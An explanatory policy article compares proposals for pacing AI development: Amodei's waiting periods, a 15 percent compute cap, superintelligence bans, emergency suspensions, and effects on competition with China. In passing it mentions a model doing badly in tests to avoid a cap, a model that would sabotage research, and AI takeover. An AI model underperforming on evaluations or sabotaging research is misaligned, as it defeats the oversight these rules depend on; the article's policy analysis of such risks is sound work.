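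Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The delay is longer for the later milestone, presumably because more generations of models go through the wait before then.

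These figures are the medians of wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model. Amodei's would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could therefore make many small improvements without triggering the wait, which would make the delay shorter than Lifland's estimate.

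A fixed waiting period also restrains a company less as AI improves. In the example, the company spends the three months working with its older model. A few generations later, the model it uses during the wait may be good enough to finish the whole job in that time. This is a good reason to let an agency extend the period, although the agency would then need to judge how fast AI was progressing. Lifland wants a longer wait from the start. Westover suggests six months, and AI Futures Project suggested nine in August.

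With a wait that long, the public could be using a model well before its developer used it for research. Outsiders would have more time to find its faults, and a model that would sabotage research could not begin until later.

Auditors would have to decide whether a particular use of AI counted as capability research. The exemption for safety work gives companies a reason to describe capability research as safety work. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell the two apart, and it would drop the exemption if companies exploited it.

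### A compute cap from a fixed date

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from AI Futures Project, would instead limit the share of its compute that each company spends on capability research. In its example, a company devotes 64 percent of its compute to such research and 19 percent to serving customers. Larsen and Dean's rough estimate is that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Companies would log and classify every job run on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify.

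Because the trigger is a date, nobody has to establish first that a model is dangerous, and a developer can't avoid the cap by making a model do badly in tests. The cap also covers all the leading companies equally, so a government would find it hard to use the cap against one it disliked. An official who took a bribe to ignore a breach would be easier to catch, since the evidence would be in the compute records instead of an assessor's opinion.

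In August, the members of AI Futures Project agreed that strict pacing should apply once AI could automate coding, but disagreed about whether it should begin sooner. They saw a risk in waiting for that milestone, because the government might change its mind by then, or AI might pass more dangerous milestones while people argued about whether it had reached this one.

A date avoids disputes about capability, but people would still argue about the accounts. Larsen and Dean concede that they can't define capability research precisely. They would count any work that makes AI more capable, including safety research that happens to do so. This overlap caused the largest errors in Gan's model. Companies could also disguise research as customer service by training on the data that customers generate, which the August proposal would forbid.

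The cap would be a serious mistake if the feared acceleration did not come, since companies would give up more than three-quarters of their capability research for little gain in safety. The loss depends on how much progress relies on compute. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, cites an IFP estimate that American companies' sixteenfold compute advantage over Chinese ones is worth a lead of about 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Cutting research from 64 to 15 percent of compute removes about two doublings, which would set a company back roughly seven months. Patients would wait that much longer for any drugs that better AI might discover. The companies would recover some of their costs by selling the freed compute to customers.

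Legislators could correct the cap by changing one number, and companies could quickly move their chips back to research but could not recover the lost time. The cap also allows more research compute as companies grow. If a company's total compute doubles every year, 15 percent of its compute after two years equals 60 percent of what it had at the start. Westover suggests, among other options, a fixed limit on research equal to 10 percent of a company's compute spending at the end of 2026, which would become stricter relative to the company's size as it grew.

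Larsen and Dean expect that a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put more lasting rules in place. Their start date is also unrealistic for a new statute, because the new Congress first meets that month. AI Futures Project's own forecast puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so a cap passed late that year could miss much of the acceleration it was meant to slow. Companies could voluntarily adopt the audited disclosures before a law passes. That would give competitors more reason to believe a company that claimed to be slowing down, and a later law could build on a system that already worked.

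### Bans and emergency powers

The Sanders–Casar bill's permanent ban depends on a capability, because the bill defines superintelligence partly by comparison with human performance. If superintelligent systems prove impossible or very distant, the ban will do little harm. But if courts interpret the definition broadly, it could prohibit useful systems that outperform people at many tasks. Westover's comparison with the cliff applies here too, because a company may not know that it is building a superintelligence until it has one. Enforcing the ban in time would probably require a limit on something easier to observe, such as training compute or the use of AI in research.

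The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, proposes an international ban that, as Westover describes it, would last until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely. Unlike the Sanders–Casar ban, this one has a condition for ending, but the governments involved would have to agree that scientists had met it. If they disagreed, the ban could long outlast the danger, or a member could leave too soon.

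Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, then negotiate either this kind of ban or an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. A treaty takes longer to arrange than a domestic law because another government has to agree. But AI Futures Project thinks a treaty could gain years or even decades, compared with about a year for a US law alone.

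Under the House's Frontier Act, the commerce secretary alone would judge whether an "imminent catastrophic risk" justified a suspension. A suspension can begin and end quickly. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic model that the government had suspended was available again after 19 days. But because the risk must be "imminent", the secretary could not act until the danger was close. If a company needed a year to secure its models against theft, an emergency order could stop its work, but the models would still be insecure.

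Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for any power to block models, so that officials don't make secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would still give the government this power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

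### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What sets it off | Cost if unnecessary | Main danger if late | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | A model passes a set level without matching safety | Delay to useful models | Someone has already stolen or misused the model | The agency accepts new evidence |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days (Amodei) | A company trains a much stronger model | Small if AI doesn't speed up research | Existing models already speed up research | Each wait ends by itself |
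| 15 percent compute cap (Larsen and Dean) | A date, January 2027 | Perhaps seven months of progress | It misses part of the acceleration | Whoever set the cap raises it |
| Permanent ban (Sanders and Casar) | AI meets the definition of superintelligence | Small, unless the definition covers useful systems | The system already exists | Congress repeals it |
| International ban (MIRI) | Governments conclude a treaty | Possibly years of lost benefits | The system already exists | Governments agree that the science is ready |
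| Emergency suspension (Frontier Act) | The commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | An interruption, perhaps of weeks | No time to build safeguards | The government lifts it |

The waiting period is the easiest proposal to defend to people with different forecasts, since it does little harm when it isn't needed. Apart from Anthropic's own steps, it also produces the shortest delay of the proposals whose delay has been modelled. A compute cap produces a longer delay, but a legislature has to be fairly confident that rapid acceleration is coming before it accepts the drawbacks. Audited compute disclosures would help to enforce almost any of these rules, including the waiting period, because without them a company could break the rule on some of its chips and misreport their use. A legislature could therefore require disclosures and a waiting period first, and prepare a cap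 without yet imposing it.

Capability thresholds could be the most precise of these tools, but they depend on tests and safety cases that don't yet exist. A law could reasonably give an agency the power now to block a model on clear evidence of danger, but it would be unwise to rely on that power alone.

### Who would benefit from the rules?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, argues that Anthropic wants to use safety laws against its competitors, writing that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious". *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece in OhmyNews that takes his side, reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want the law to cover models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of what the leading models now use. A startup that adapted a freely available model of that size could then face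 the same duties as Anthropic, with far less money for lawyers and testing.

This objection is serious for a low compute threshold but less serious for Amodei's outline, which would cover only frontier companies. In June, Anthropic proposed revenue and spending thresholds meant to capture very large developers. If the law applied only to developers that exceeded these as well as the compute threshold, most startups would be exempt.

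Anthropic's lobbying gives people reason to distrust its essays. Diario TI reports that a draft bill from the company, made public in October, would have overridden state laws, whereas Amodei now wants states to be free to go further. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks the company lobbies for minimal oversight whatever Amodei writes. Bullock fears rules that are too weak, while Sacks fears rules that are too broad. Either concern would be a good reason for Congress to choose the thresholds without relying on Anthropic's draft.

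Other companies have interests too. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, and Leicht (2026) notes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that cynics see Meta as better at selling mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A compute cap would suit a company like that. OpenAI's own plan, published within hours of Amodei's essay, relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives the government no specific role.

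The White House has refused to slow AI development. Even if Democrats controlled Congress, the president could veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses. A law that passes soon will probably have to appeal to people who don't want AI to slow down, which favours rules that would impose little burden if those people's forecasts prove right.

### Would China take the lead?

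Opponents also fear that China would continue at full speed while the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that this overlooks how much Chinese companies learn from American ones. They train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy specialised training data for much less once it is a few months old, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these shortcuts.

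If American companies released less, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. Suppose following the leaders is worth about six months of progress to China. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to copy, and the gap might barely change. This assumes that American companies would continue their research during the delay.

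Limits on research are riskier. ChinaTalk expects that they would make the United States lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If American companies reduced research from 64 to 15 percent of their compute while Chinese companies kept theirs at 64 percent, the American advantage in research compute would fall from sixteenfold to just under fourfold, or about six months at IFP's rate. If Chinese companies recovered half of that through copying, as IFP estimates they do now, the remaining lead would be about three months, a thin margin given how many of these numbers are uncertain.

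ChinaTalk's argument also weakens if copying becomes harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have reduced the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections hold, China will fall further behind at first. But Chinese companies would then lose less from an American slowdown, because they would already be learning less from American companies.

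The risk of theft is a reason to slow down. AI Futures Project believes American companies are far from able to protect their models against a foreign state, so if they race ahead, China could soon have the same capabilities. A company that slowed its research and improved its security might end up with a larger lead. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely, and it wants the United States to speed up again if China is about to dominate.

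IFP recommends that the government use its dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. This would give both countries the option of an agreement without committing either to one.

### The politics of slowing down and restarting

Leicht thinks the US government will try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has worked out a good method. He expects further incidents or news of rapid self-improvement to frighten politicians, and no longer thinks competition with China will stop them from acting alone. Without a prepared method, they might close a laboratory or two, ban new models or order companies to use all their compute for customers.

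He divides the possible methods into limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress a company may make at a time. He wants the government to prepare all three and use them in sequence. Compute limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he considers them fairly easy to game.

Leicht also separates pacing from safety regulation. Someone could oppose detailed safety rules and still want AI to develop more slowly, so that network defenders and legislators had time to respond. He argues that slower development could even help people who want AI to succeed commercially, because a sudden crisis might lead the government to take control of the industry. But few people know what pacing would involve in practice, so opponents attack policies its supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits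 their policies wouldn't deliver.

He is much more sceptical of a full pause, because a country that stopped might have to resume later in a worse position. AI Futures Project describes one way this could happen under an international agreement. Chips would accumulate while companies could not use them for research, so AI could advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Under a domestic pause, companies could also prepare training data to use as soon as the pause ended.

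A compute cap poses a milder version of the same problem. Lifting a 15 percent cap all at once could more than quadruple a company's research compute within days. Legislators could instead raise the cap in three steps, to 24, 39 and then 64 percent. Each step would let research compute grow by about 60 percent, and evaluators could test the resulting models before the next increase. Waiting periods largely avoid the problem because each model's wait ends separately.
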